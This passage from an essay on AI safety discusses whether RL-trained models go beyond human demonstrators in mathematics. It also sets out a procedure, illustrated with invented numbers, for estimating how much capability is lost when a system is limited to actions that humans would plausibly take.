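Models trained with reinforcement learning produced new mathematical results in 2026, but a model can go beyond what mathematicians have achieved without taking a step that none of them would take. Almost any long message is new, so a proof's novelty doesn't show that the model took such a step. Suppose a proof depends on 30 choices of approach, and experts would make each one a tenth of the time. The chance that an expert makes all 30 is 10⁻³⁰, so people might never find the proof, but every choice would pass a threshold of 0.01.

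To show that a model had gone beyond what human demonstrators would do, researchers would need to identify a step in its proof that experts would not have tried. They could train an imitator only on mathematics written before the result, find the steps it assigns the lowest probabilities, and ask specialists whether they would have considered those steps. They would also need to know how many failed attempts preceded the published proof, because a model could reach the same theorem through a lucky search of ordinary ideas or through a new way of thinking.

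A useful new concept would be stronger evidence than a new theorem. Byrnes's impression is that mathematicians broadly agree that language models have not yet produced new conceptual frameworks of that kind, though one clear counterexample would refute this. The pass@k experiments can't settle the question either, because they tested much smaller models on problems with known answers.

### Measuring the loss on a particular task

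A designer can estimate the cost of a limit before deployment:

1. Collect several hundred recent cases that the imitator has not seen, including some long and unusual ones.
2. Run the imitator, the limited system and an unrestricted system on the same cases with the same computing budget. Use a simulator, or record proposals without carrying them out.
3. Have people judge the true value of each result without knowing which system produced it. The difference between the unrestricted and limited systems estimates the gap, and the difference between the limited system and the imitator estimates the gain.
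4. Examine every case where the unrestricted system had the higher proxy score, and ask demonstrators whether they would have taken the blocked action.
5. Plot the imitator's pass@k on these cases, and use 3/p to estimate how many samples the system needs to find the best permitted actions.
6. Repeat the test with other thresholds and other units of action.

The fourth step matters most, because it separates the cost of the limit from errors in estimating it. With invented numbers, suppose the unrestricted system had the higher proxy score in 60 of 300 cases:

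| What the reviewers found | Cases | What it means for the designer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result was no better in true value | 38 | No capability lost |
| The result was better, and demonstrators often do the same | 10 | The imitator needs more or better data |
| The result was better, but demonstrators rarely do the same | 7 | A lower threshold might help |
| The result was better, and no demonstrator would have done it | 5 | The cost of staying within human support |

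The limited system missed a better result in 22 cases, but only five of those losses, or 1.7 per cent of all cases, came from forbidding novel actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 4 per cent. Demonstrators may also claim in hindsight that they would have thought of a good idea, so it helps to ask some of them for their own solutions before showing them the system's.

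The measured gap between the restricted and unrestricted systems can be too small, because the unrestricted system doesn't always find the best action. It can also be too large if the restricted system had less training or a poorer search. Evaluators can give the restricted system a few of the best permitted actions people can think of and check whether it rates them as good, which helps show whether the gap comes from a strict limit or a weak search.

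A small test can also miss rare but valuable novel actions. If such an action would help in one case in 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such case. A hospital that expects most of the benefit to come from a few extraordinary cures should therefore add difficult past cases to the test and report their results separately. Mixing them with routine cases would make the average gap depend on how many difficult ones the designer included.
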